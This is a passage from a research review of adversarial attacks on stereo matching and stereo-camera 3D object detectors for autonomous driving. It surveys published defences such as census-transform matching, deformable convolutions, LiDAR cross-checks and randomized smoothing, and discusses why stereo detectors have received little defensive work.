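This network's comparison outputs only 0 or 1, so it has no useful derivative and PGD gets no gradient through it. The network can therefore look safe only because the attack can't start. To test it fairly, Cheng and colleagues replaced the comparison, during the attack only, with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

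Their sigmoid may be too steep to solve the problem. They use a constant of 100,000 to keep its output close to 0 or 1. The printed formula puts the constant outside the sigmoid, but it can have this effect only if it multiplies the difference inside. If it does, two pixels that differ by one grey level (1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale) give the sigmoid an input of 392, where its slope is zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The attack would then receive gradients almost only from pixels nearly equal in brightness, and an attack with a gentler curve would probably do more damage.

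When Cheng and colleagues replaced the census transform with plain absolute differences, the error under the weakest attack was 18.20%, compared with 2.46% for the census version without left-image features. They attribute the gap to the census transform's lack of a derivative. The missing derivative makes a harmful perturbation harder to find, but it doesn't make the match more reliable.

The census transform also can't help against a printed pattern of identical blocks, because identical blocks have identical codes. Among complete detectors, it would be easiest to add to StereoDETR, which uses its correlation volume only to estimate depth. DSGN would be harder to adapt because it also uses the features in its volume to recognise objects, and census codes contain much less information about what an object is.

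### Deformable convolutions and explicit matching

Berger and colleagues kept the learned features but changed the layers around them. An ordinary convolution combines values from a fixed grid around each pixel. A deformable convolution learns to shift each sampling point:

y(p) = Σ_k w_k · x(p + p_k + Δp_k)

Here p is the pixel, p_k is a position in the grid, w_k is its weight, and Δp_k is the shift, which the network calculates from the image. Berger and colleagues think the layer learns to sample similar-looking places and so avoids some of the adversarial signal. They combined the layer with explicit matching, as in DeepPruner.

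They trained several versions of PSMNet and built a new universal tile for each, with a budget of 0.02.

| Version of PSMNet | D1 error under attack |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.72% |
| 6 deformable convolutions | 66.10% |
| 25 deformable convolutions | 52.10% |
| 25 deformable convolutions and explicit matching | 39.47% |
| Original, fine-tuned on attacked images | 35.75% |
| 25 deformable convolutions, explicit matching and fine-tuning | 33.85% |

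Without any training on attacks, the modified design was almost as robust as the fine-tuned original. Removing the deformable convolutions from AANet raised its error from 48.43% to 54.32%, which supports the explanation. The changes also made PSMNet about 70% more robust on average to ordinary noise, blur and compression.

According to the paper's abstract, the components reduce the effect of attacks by up to 60.5%. The fall from 87.72% to 39.47% is a 55% reduction, so the 60.5% figure may come from another budget or dataset.

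A universal tile is also a fairly weak attack. AANet already has both components, yet the 40-step attack by Wong and colleagues made its output wrong at about 87% of pixels. The components seem useful against a fixed pattern, but an attacker with the network's parameters can overcome them.

### Why left-right consistency can miss a printed pattern

A standard way to detect bad matches is to match in both directions. If the left pixel at column x has disparity d, it matches the right pixel at column x − d, and matching back from there should return to column x. Most networks output disparities only for the left image. Running the network again with both images mirrored and swapped gives the disparities for the right image, but doubles the matching time.

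A printed pattern can produce wrong matches that pass the check, which detects only disagreement between the left-to-right and right-to-left searches. Suppose a board has four identical bars at columns 100, 108, 116 and 124 of the left image. With a true disparity of 20 pixels, they appear at columns 80, 88, 96 and 104 of the right image. If the network matches each bar in the left image to the next bar along in the right image, the disparity becomes 12, and with KITTI's cameras the board appears 32 metres away instead of 19. The bar at 100 matches the one at 88, and the return search from 88 leads back to 100, so the match passes. Only the bar at 124 in the left image and the bar at 80 in the right image have no partner.

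Those unmatched ends are weak evidence of an attack, because the check also fails along the edge of every ordinary object, where one camera sees background that the other can't. Comparing colours after lining up the two images has the same weakness, since neighbouring bars look alike. The light attack by Zhou and colleagues could also pass the check, because the result is the same in both directions if the brightest spot in each image matches the brightest spot in the other.

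Separate perturbations to each image might fail the left-right consistency check more often, because nothing in those attacks makes the two disparity maps agree. An attacker who knew about the check could add a penalty for disagreement to the attack's loss. No published study seems to have tested the check against either kind of attack.

### Comparing stereo with single-image depth

*TRUST-Stereo* (2026) notes that monocular depth networks, which use a single image, have an advantage over stereo matching on blank and repetitive surfaces. A monocular estimate is therefore an appealing check on the stereo result for a printed pattern.

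The difficulty is scale. As *Diving into the Fusion of Monocular Priors for Generalized Stereo Matching* (2025) explains, monocular depth is usually relative, whereas disparity gives absolute depth. A check would first have to fit the two together, for example by choosing a scale s and an offset t so that

d_stereo ≈ s · m + t

where m is the monocular estimate of inverse depth. Regions that fit badly would be suspicious. When a patch in *DepthVanish* made a board at 7 metres appear to be at 14.1, it removed about 28 pixels of disparity, which should stand out. A shift of a third of a pixel, enough to misplace a car 30 metres away, almost certainly wouldn't. The check would also miss a camera that had turned slightly sideways, because the offset t would absorb a change that is nearly equal across the image.

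*Fast-FoundationStereo* (Wen, Dewan and Birchfield, 2025) already compares stereo and monocular depth automatically, though to clean up training data rather than to detect attacks. It converts both depth maps into surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, and filters out pixels where these disagree. This wouldn't work well as a defence, because a flat board facing the camera has the same surface normal at 7 metres as at 14, so a false distance would show up only at its edges.

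Some matching networks, such as PromptStereo, already use monocular depth. *Rethinking Monocular Depth Embedding for Generalized Stereo Matching* (2026) found that, among networks trained on the same synthetic images, those using Depth Anything V2 were clearly more accurate. *FoundationStereo* uses the internal features of Depth Anything V2 instead of its depth map, to avoid the problem of scale. But once the features are part of the matching network, they no longer provide an independent check, because an attacker with the parameters can calculate gradients through the whole network.

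The only published attack on a stereo network with a monocular component seems to be the patch search by Liu and colleagues, which included MonSter among its nine targets. The most effective patch they found against MonSter was a plain white rectangle of repeated blocks with many holes. It produced a D1 error of 74.8% inside the patch. Of the nine networks, only Unimatch had a lower error, and it has no monocular component. So monocular knowledge gave MonSter little protection, if any. But the networks differ in many other ways, and a clear answer would require attacking the same network with and without the monocular component.

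A separate monocular check would also take computing time. *TRUST-Stereo* points out that the large version of Depth Anything V2 needs too much computation for real-time use, while the small one may produce poorer features in difficult areas. An attacker might also fool both estimates at once. Researchers have attacked monocular networks more often than stereo ones, according to Liu and colleagues, but nobody appears to have tried a single pattern against a stereo network and a monocular check together.

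### LiDAR, radar and earlier frames

LiDAR provides absolute distances, so it avoids the problem of scale. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a check for vehicles with one LiDAR and two cameras. The software calculates a disparity map from the cameras, then builds a second one by projecting the LiDAR points into the same image. It raises an alarm if the error between the two maps exceeds a threshold. According to *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, which covers the same method, developers set the threshold using data recorded in safe conditions, so they don't need examples of attacks.

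This is one of the few output checks designed for stereo, but it checks the depth map, not the 3D boxes. Its test for a mismatched pixel is modelled on KITTI's, and the alarm seems to depend on a single error value for the whole map, so it probably shares the D1 error's weaknesses for distant cars. Comparing the LiDAR points inside each predicted box with the box's distance would probably be more sensitive.

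Having other sensors doesn't always protect a vehicle from attack. Wong and colleagues argued that perturbing the cameras wouldn't make a vehicle fail, since it could still get depth from other sensors. But in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until software combining a camera and LiDAR failed to detect them. In tests based on 100 KITTI scenes per object, more than 91% of the attacks succeeded. A 3D-printed object evaded LiDAR detection in 107 of 108 frames recorded from a vehicle. In simulation, a vehicle running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

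Comparing stereo and LiDAR distances would not detect this attack, because both could be correct. The cone still reflects the laser and has a disparity, but the software doesn't recognise it as an obstacle. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise found recent LiDAR detectors fragile when an attacker shifts the measured points. A LiDAR's distances are therefore more reliable than the boxes a network derives from them, although lasers can also create false points.

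Radar also measures distance directly, but it measures an object's sideways position much less precisely than a camera, so software may struggle to match a reading to a particular bounding box. No published work seems to use radar to detect attacks on stereo. Many cars have radar-based emergency braking, which could act as a last resort, but Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such systems in popular car models failed to prevent crashes 60% of the time.

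A check could also use earlier frames, which the vehicle has already recorded. It could flag a car whose apparent distance jumps from 15 metres to 30 between two frames. But a repeating pattern needn't cause a jump. The fence with bars 12 centimetres apart, described earlier, can appear 1.29 times as far away as it is, whatever its true distance. If the vehicle drives towards it at 10 metres per second, the apparent distance falls smoothly at 12.9 metres per second. The software can detect the error from this difference only if it knows the fence is stationary. Otherwise, the fence appears to be moving towards the vehicle at 2.9 metres per second.

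### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what normal input looks like and flags anything unusual. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Object Detection Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on LiDAR scenes viewed from above. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs reconstructs normal scenes well and attacked ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

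The method reached an AUC of 0.8, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked scene gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one 80% of the time. In a vehicle that processes ten or more frames a second, that would cause either frequent false alarms or many missed attacks. The paper's abstract doesn't mention attacks designed to evade the autoencoder.

The method was built for 3D detectors, but not stereo-based ones. Pseudo-LiDAR would be the natural stereo approach to try it on, because it also produces a point cloud. The autoencoder would have to learn stereo's ordinary errors, such as the streaks of points behind a car, and might then accept similar errors caused by an attack.

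In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues study how to detect attacks on end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. They tested blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the camera, and digital ghost objects in the CARLA simulator. They don't address sound or interference that disturbs only one camera of a stereo pair, which could be an interesting test of matching.

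### Detectors that change at random

Attackers usually optimise a pattern for one fixed detector. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by generating new detectors for every frame. The defence protects single-camera 2D detectors, mainly a version of YOLO, a fast and widely used design.

A generator network turns random noise into small changes to the trained detector's weights:

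Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ holds a layer's original weights, and B and A are thin matrices whose product has rank 4. This low-rank form cuts the generator from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The same noise determines how the software shuffles pixels within 4-by-4 blocks before detection, and training adapts each generated detector to its own shuffle.

In the always-on mode, ten generated detectors process each frame. A patch rarely hides an object from all of them, so strong disagreement about an uncertain box suggests that an attack is hiding a real object. The on-demand mode runs only the original detector until a tracked object vanishes abruptly for three frames, then switches on the others.

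Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove towards it. Between 8 and 4 metres away, the patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame. Averaged over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with the defence in always-on mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. The defences were less effective in a separate test organised by a third party, where they reduced attack success rates from 72–76% to 22–35%. Digital patches on cars succeeded 25–29% of the time with the defence and 87–91% without it.

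They also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew everything except the random noise. The best of these hid the stop sign in 25.7% of images, only slightly more than the 19.5% for an attack designed without considering the defence. This is a better test than most defences in this field have had, but it may understate the danger. When Wu and colleagues optimised a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, its success rate fell from about 62% to 22% even against the undefended detector. The optimisation was evidently working poorly, and a better-tuned attack might do more harm.

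The main practical drawback is speed. On a small computer designed for robots and vehicles, the always-on mode ran at 5.4 frames per second. The on-demand mode reached 68.7 when idle and averaged 13.9 under attack. It can protect only objects that the original detector has already found at least once, and neither mode targets ghost objects.

Adapting the method to stereo wouldn't be straightforward, because shuffling pixels within blocks can move matching points to different rows and change their disparity by several pixels. Random weights alone would avoid this problem but protect less. In one test on stop signs, they reduced the attack's success rate only to 61.3%, while weights and shuffling together reduced it to 19.5%. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier defence that used random weights for LiDAR-based 3D detection, which is the closest this approach has come to a stereo 3D detector.

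A defence could shuffle only the copy of the left image that StereoDETR uses to recognise objects, and leave the matching step alone. This might stop a patch from hiding a car, but it wouldn't stop the patch from changing the car's estimated distance.

### Certified guarantees

The defences above have only been shown to work in tests, and a stronger attack could still show that they fail. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output. No one appears to have published such a proof for stereo matching or for a stereo 3D detector.

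The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that this answer can't change as long as the total perturbation is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. R limits the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes.

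That limit is very small for a stereo pair. With noise of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, and probabilities of 99% and 1%, R is 0.58. StereoDETR's two images contain about 2.2 million values, so changing each by 0.02 produces a total change of about 30, roughly fifty times R. Noise strong enough to guarantee protection against a change that large would erase the images.

Depth is also a number, not a class, so the defence can't choose the most common answer. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which extends the method to per-pixel labels, mentions median smoothing, a variant that certifies object detectors using the median prediction over the noisy copies. For a perturbation of total size r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original predictions. If r equals σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. Guaranteeing the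 position of a car 40 metres away would require both percentiles to stay within about a sixth of a pixel of the true disparity, despite heavy noise in the images.

Even then, randomized smoothing would be slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. StereoDETR takes 17.6 milliseconds per image pair, so running it on 1,000 noisy copies one after another would take 17.6 seconds.

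Certified defences against patches have a similar problem. *ARES*, a framework for vehicle detectors, defaults to a faster, less secure mode because certifiably robust detection takes so much computation. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker, which repeats detection with different parts of the image masked, takes almost 97 times as long as a single detection. At that ratio, StereoDETR would take about 1.7 seconds per image pair. A stereo version would probably take longer, since it would have to hide the patch in both images without knowing its disparity, so it would need to try several positions in the right image for every mask in the left.

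## Why stereo detectors received so little defensive work

Only one research group seems to have built a defence for a complete stereo 3D detector, in papers from 2020 and 2022. Nobody has asked researchers why they chose other problems, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely explanation is that few people study the security of these detectors, since published attacks on them are nearly as rare as defences. The difficulty of attacking and retraining stereo detectors probably contributed, as did a belief that they were safe. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because LiDAR detectors are also hard to attack and retrain, and they have many more defences.

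### The claims of 2020 and 2022

In November 2020, Sun and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work on defending stereo-based 3D object detectors. They seem to have been correct. Two months earlier, Wong and colleagues had posted a paper on stereo matching that included a section on defences, but they measured disparity and did not test a detector.

In the 2022 journal paper, Sun and colleagues make the broader claim that nobody had specifically designed a defence for "stereo-based models", a term that includes matching networks. They cite Wong's paper just before this, but only as evidence that stereo networks are vulnerable. They may have left out its defence, fine-tuning on attacked images, because that method works for any network.

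Two other defences are harder to exclude because both were designed for stereo matching. Cheng and colleagues published the first version of theirs in 2021, and Berger and colleagues posted theirs on 12 December 2021. Sun and colleagues submitted their paper in September 2021 and revised it in February 2022, so they could have mentioned both, though Berger's paper was only eight weeks old by then. The broader claim was out of date by the time the journal published it in April 2022, but it still seems to have been true for complete detectors, apart from the group's own earlier method.

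### Defences available in late 2026

Work on stereo matching has continued slowly. The most recent defence, in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025), combines a network's internal features from several versions of the input, after aligning them with the original, and needs no retraining. According to the paper, no earlier test-time defence, meaning one that works only while the network is in use, had proved effective for stereo matching, so the researchers had to adapt two general smoothing techniques as baselines.

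The table lists the published defences built for stereo.

| First published | Defence | What it protects | Tested on 3D boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Fine-tuning on attacked images (Wong and colleagues) | Stereo matching | No |
| November 2020 | SmoothStereo (Sun and colleagues) | Stereo R-CNN | Yes |
| 2021 | Matching by census transform (Cheng and colleagues) | Stereo matching | No |
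| 2021 | Comparison of stereo and LiDAR disparity maps | Stereo depth map | No |
| December 2021 | Deformable convolutions and explicit matching (Berger and colleagues) | Stereo matching | No |
| April 2022 | SmoothStereoV2 (Sun and colleagues) | Stereo R-CNN and AANet | Yes |
| June 2025 | Training on random patches (Liu and colleagues) | Stereo matching | No |
| October 2025 | Combining aligned features (*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*) | Stereo matching | No |

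Other defences may exist in less visible places, but researchers who work on stereo also describe a gap. *DepthVanish* says that stereo has had relatively little attention and lacks effective defences, whereas researchers have attacked single-image depth estimation extensively and developed several defences for it.

### How other models compare

Research on adversarial robustness began much earlier for image classifiers than for stereo detectors. Researchers first described adversarial perturbations for classifiers in 2013. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks more than a hundred models, which it tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The nearest equivalent for stereo matching, DispBench by Agnihotri and colleagues, covers four networks. Nothing similar seems to exist for stereo 3D detectors.

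Attacks on stereo also came later than attacks on other tasks more complex than classification. According to Wong and colleagues, attacks on object detection and segmentation appeared in 2017, and attacks on optical flow (the estimation of motion between two frames) in 2019. Their paper was the first on attacks against stereo matching.

LiDAR detectors are a fairer comparison because they produce the same kind of output. The tables in the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues list 28 defences for spatial perception, which covers 3D detection, depth estimation, mapping and related tasks. Twelve of the 28 protect 3D object detectors, nearly all of them LiDAR-based, and none protects a stereo system.

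These counts are rough. At least two of the twelve deal with fog or other bad weather, not attackers. The survey also leaves out SmoothStereo and every stereo matching defence in the table above, so its count of zero for stereo is too low. Even if every missing stereo defence were added, only SmoothStereo and its successor would count as defences for a stereo detector.

The LiDAR studies are also broader. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked eight detectors by moving, adding and removing points. They also examined nine general defences and a new form of adversarial training. Simple changes to the input, such as flipping it, helped little once the attacker knew about them. Adversarial training helped but reduced accuracy on normal scans, so their version balances the losses on normal and attacked scans. For stereo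 detectors, the only comparison of defences is between SmoothStereo and ordinary adversarial training, on Stereo R-CNN alone.

Even so, LiDAR detectors are well studied only in comparison with stereo detectors. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* says that very few robustness studies exist and that they cover only older models. It compares two recent detectors with two older ones and finds the recent ones just as vulnerable.

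Surround-camera detectors, which combine images from several cameras around a vehicle, have also attracted a lot of attention. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) tested single-camera and surround-camera designs with both faint perturbations and patches. In November 2026, Cui and colleagues described a method that builds one model of an altered traffic cone and generates both camera images and LiDAR returns from it. The method also covers the earlier frames that a detector keeps in memory, and it suppressed detection of the cone in three detectors.

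Most of this newer work concerns attacks, and even some kinds of attack have received little study. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) credits another 2025 paper with the first physical attack that makes a camera-based 3D detector report an object that isn't there. The attack uses a poster laid on the road. Defences do exist. *AD²* (2026), for example, trains a classifier to detect attacks from inconsistencies between overlapping camera views and between successive frames. This idea should suit stereo well, because the two views of a stereo pair overlap almost completely, but no one seems to have tried it on stereo detectors.

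### Difficulty and cost

The attacks on DSGN and Stereo R-CNN showed that stereo detectors are not hard to break, though attacking them takes more programming than attacking classifiers. Sun and colleagues argue that stereo models are harder to attack because they have many more parts and have to locate objects, whereas a classifier has a feature extractor and a final layer that picks a label.

The lack of a standard attack is a more practical obstacle. Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack works only on classifiers, so it can't be applied directly to a detector. They used one of its components, AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack and restarts from the best point found so far. They also attacked an object's class and its location separately, which is one way to deal with a loss made of several terms.

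Many LiDAR detectors also complicate attacks, because they group points into small cubes and average them, which gives all the points in a cube the same gradient. An ordinary attack therefore moves them all in the same direction and does less harm than it could. Zhang, Hou and Yuan identified this problem and still tested the detectors. Both groups worked around such problems, so complicated losses and awkward gradients can't be the main reason stereo detectors received so little defensive work.

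The amount of computation needed was a constraint in 2020. About 70 of StereoDETR's input pairs contain as many numbers as all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset that many classifier defences use. Wong and colleagues used KITTI images shrunk to about a third of their original pixels. Even then, a one-step attack took 0.87 seconds per pair on top of running the network, compared with about 30 seconds for 40 steps.

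At those speeds, attacking each of KITTI's 3,712 detection training pairs once would take 54 minutes with a one-step attack and about 31 hours with a 40-step attack. Adversarial training normally repeats the attack on every pass through the data, so a hundred passes with 40 steps would take more than four months on one card, before counting the detector's own layers or the full image size.

The defences that researchers did build also took a lot of computing power for a small laboratory. Berger and colleagues needed four graphics cards for 9 to 11 hours to fine-tune each matching network, and say the same job could take up to a week on a standard workstation. Each of their modified networks took about four days to train on four cards. They present the new layers partly as a way to avoid the computation needed to train on attacked images, although someone still has to train the new network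 once.

Computing time is a much weaker explanation now that detectors as fast as StereoDETR exist. If calculating a gradient takes about three times as long as StereoDETR's normal run of 17.6 milliseconds, ten PGD steps and one training update would take about 0.6 seconds per stereo pair. One pass through KITTI's training set would then take about 36 minutes, and a hundred passes about two and a half days. This is a rough estimate, but a university group could run the experiment. StereoDETR only appeared in 2025, so researchers may yet study its security.

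### The belief that stereo was safe

Before 2020, researchers had good theoretical reason to expect stereo to resist attack, since two images can determine depth through geometry, without any training. Wong and colleagues repeatedly call their success in attacking it surprising. People who thought geometry protected stereo had little reason to look for attacks, and even less to build defences.

Wong and colleagues also played down the danger. In their ethics statement, they wrote that the perturbations "cannot (and should not) cause harm outside of the academic setting", because vehicles have other distance sensors and the attacks were slow. They conceded that a determined attacker might find a way to cause harm, but mostly saw the attacks as a tool for understanding and improving networks.

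The point about speed became much weaker fifteen months later, when two of the same researchers helped develop the universal pattern, which an attacker can add to images in real time. In that paper, Berger and colleagues call security worries about patterns made for one image far-fetched, but say that a pattern that works across images and networks could be a concern.

The argument about other sensors is only partly convincing. The attack by Cui and colleagues deals with cameras and LiDAR together. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that blurring the camera images reduced both detection accuracy and depth accuracy in every camera-radar model tested. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because blur isn't optimised to mislead a particular model, and in some tests it was very strong, spreading each pixel over an area up to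 75 or 80 pixels across. The results do show that adding radar doesn't stop degraded camera images from affecting a detector.

Relying on other sensors can also leave nobody responsible for defending stereo detectors. In 2025, Liu and colleagues suggested using LiDAR measurements to correct stereo errors, but did not test this because their work covered only vision.

It is hard to say how much these beliefs held back research. No one seems to have written that they avoided stereo because they thought it was safe. The idea that geometry offers protection could explain why the first attack came as late as 2020, but work on detectors still didn't pick up after that attack disproved it.

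### Does accurate depth protect a detector?

Stereo detectors might need fewer defences than single-camera ones if accurate depth made a detector robust. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that it does among detectors that estimate depth to place image features on a map seen from above. BEVDepth, which learns depth from LiDAR measurements, kept more of its score under attack than BEVDet, a similar detector trained without direct depth supervision.

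The table gives results on nuScenes, a driving dataset with surround cameras. The dataset's detection score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and other properties. The attacked score is an average over several attacks and strengths. R50 and R101 are the smaller and larger versions of the same image network.

| Detector | How it handles depth | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Share kept |
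|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, R50 | Estimates it | 0.377 | 0.107 | 28% |
| BEVDepth, R50 | Estimates it, with LiDAR supervision | 0.406 | 0.149 | 37% |
| BEVDet, R101 | Estimates it | 0.386 | 0.127 | 33% |
| BEVDepth, R101 | Estimates it, with LiDAR supervision | 0.417 | 0.153 | 37% |
| DETR3D | No depth estimate | 0.422 | 0.176 | 42% |
| PETR, VoVNet | No depth estimate | 0.455 | 0.153 | 34% |

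BEVDepth's advantage is consistent but modest, and all six detectors lost more than half their score. The last column is approximate because Xie and colleagues measured the unaltered scores on the full validation set and the attacked scores on a small subset. BEVDepth is also slightly larger than BEVDet, so better depth may not explain the whole difference.

These results don't settle the question for stereo, because none of the detectors matches two side-by-side images. BEVDepth estimates depth more accurately because it learned better cues from images, whereas a stereo detector gets accurate depth by matching pixels between two views, which an attacker can disrupt. Accuracy on normal images is therefore a poor guide to depth accuracy under attack.

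DSGN is the closest stereo counterpart to BEVDepth, since it also learns depth from LiDAR measurements. A single faint PGD step still removed most of its AP3D. That test used a different dataset, metric and attack, so the result doesn't directly contradict Xie and colleagues, but it gives little reason to think that good depth estimates are enough to make a detector robust.

Another of their findings suggests the opposite. They say that detectors without an explicit depth estimate can be more robust, and DETR3D kept the largest share of its score in the table. StereoDETR and DDStereo could therefore be less robust, since they take each object's distance from a single point in a depth map. Testing this properly would require attacking the same detector twice, once with depth from a stereo pair and once with depth from a single image.

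### Researchers went elsewhere

Stereo detectors may have few defences mainly because so few people work on them. Xie and colleagues wrote about camera-based 3D detection in general, but they divided the field into single-camera and surround-camera methods and left out stereo. They were probably describing what most researchers were using in 2023.

Datasets encouraged this shift. Many surround-camera papers use nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset, and neither includes images from a forward-facing stereo pair. Researchers could not use stereo if they wanted to compare a new detector with the leading camera-based methods on those datasets.

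The KITTI dataset didn't prevent work on stereo defences, although it is small and old. Nine of the twelve detector defences in the tables by Li and colleagues used it. Its detection benchmark includes LiDAR scans and stereo images of the same scenes, but researchers defending detectors on KITTI mostly used the scans.

The small number of attacks on stereo detectors also fits this explanation. Sun and colleagues observed in 2020 that most papers introducing a new attack also train the model on attacked inputs, so defences tend to appear alongside attacks. The tables in Li and colleagues' survey list twelve attacks on 3D object detectors and twelve defences. Only two studies besides Sun's own seem to have reported detection scores for complete stereo detectors under attack. With so few attacks, it is unsurprising that there is only one line of defensive work.

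A weakness of this explanation is that it leaves open why security researchers ignored stereo when they chose their targets. They may have chosen the detectors with the best scores, or those that used the sensors they expected robotaxis to carry. There seems to be no direct evidence for either.

### Separate groups and separate scores

The few researchers who study stereo security mostly work on matching. Papers on matching attacks and defences come from computer vision or security researchers and nearly always report the share of pixels with the wrong disparity, whereas people who build detectors report AP3D. A team can therefore publish a good result on matching without running a detector.

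The two papers on SmoothStereo come from a third field. Sun and colleagues presented the first as an invited talk at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design and published the second in an IEEE journal on the design of integrated circuits. Vision and security researchers probably rarely read papers from either venue, which may be why Li and colleagues missed SmoothStereo in their survey.

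Sun and colleagues tested both a detector and a matching network but scored them differently, so their results don't show whether a given improvement in disparity leads to better bounding boxes.

Connecting the two areas would take little work. Pseudo-LiDAR accepts almost any depth network, so someone could replace its matching network with a hardened version of PSMNet, the first of which dates from 2020, and measure AP3D under attack. Nobody seems to have done this, and the test is too simple for high costs to explain why. Its absence is the best sign that the division between the groups has had some effect.

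### Stereo cameras in use

The lack of defences for stereo matters beyond research because many products use stereo cameras. Subaru has based its EyeSight driver-assistance system on a pair of cameras behind the windscreen since 2008, and it still sells cars with them. The autonomous tractor that John Deere announced in 2022 has six pairs of cameras. PerceptIn's shuttles used stereo, and so do many drones. Robot builders can also buy ready-made stereo cameras, such as the RealSense range, which Intel developed.

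It's less clear how many of these products contain a stereo 3D detector of the kind tested on KITTI. Manufacturers rarely publish how their software detects obstacles from images. A drone or tractor may not need one, since it can avoid a collision by stopping for any surface that is too close.

For products like these, weaknesses in stereo matching probably matter more than the shortage of defences for Stereo R-CNN or DSGN. The light attack by Zhou and colleagues and the scratched cover by He and colleagues have both worked on commercial stereo devices. A product without a neural network isn't necessarily safe either, since the patches by Liu and colleagues also worked on hand-designed matchers.

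Cars are in between, because a driver-assistance system needs some form of object detection as well as depth to distinguish cars, pedestrians and shadows. It may combine the two very differently from the published detectors, and may also use radar or checks over several frames. Without access to the software, outside researchers can't tell whether an attack on DSGN would affect such a car. They could test the finished car with printed patches or lights, as Zhou and colleagues did with the drone, but no published test of this kind seems to cover a production car with stereo cameras.
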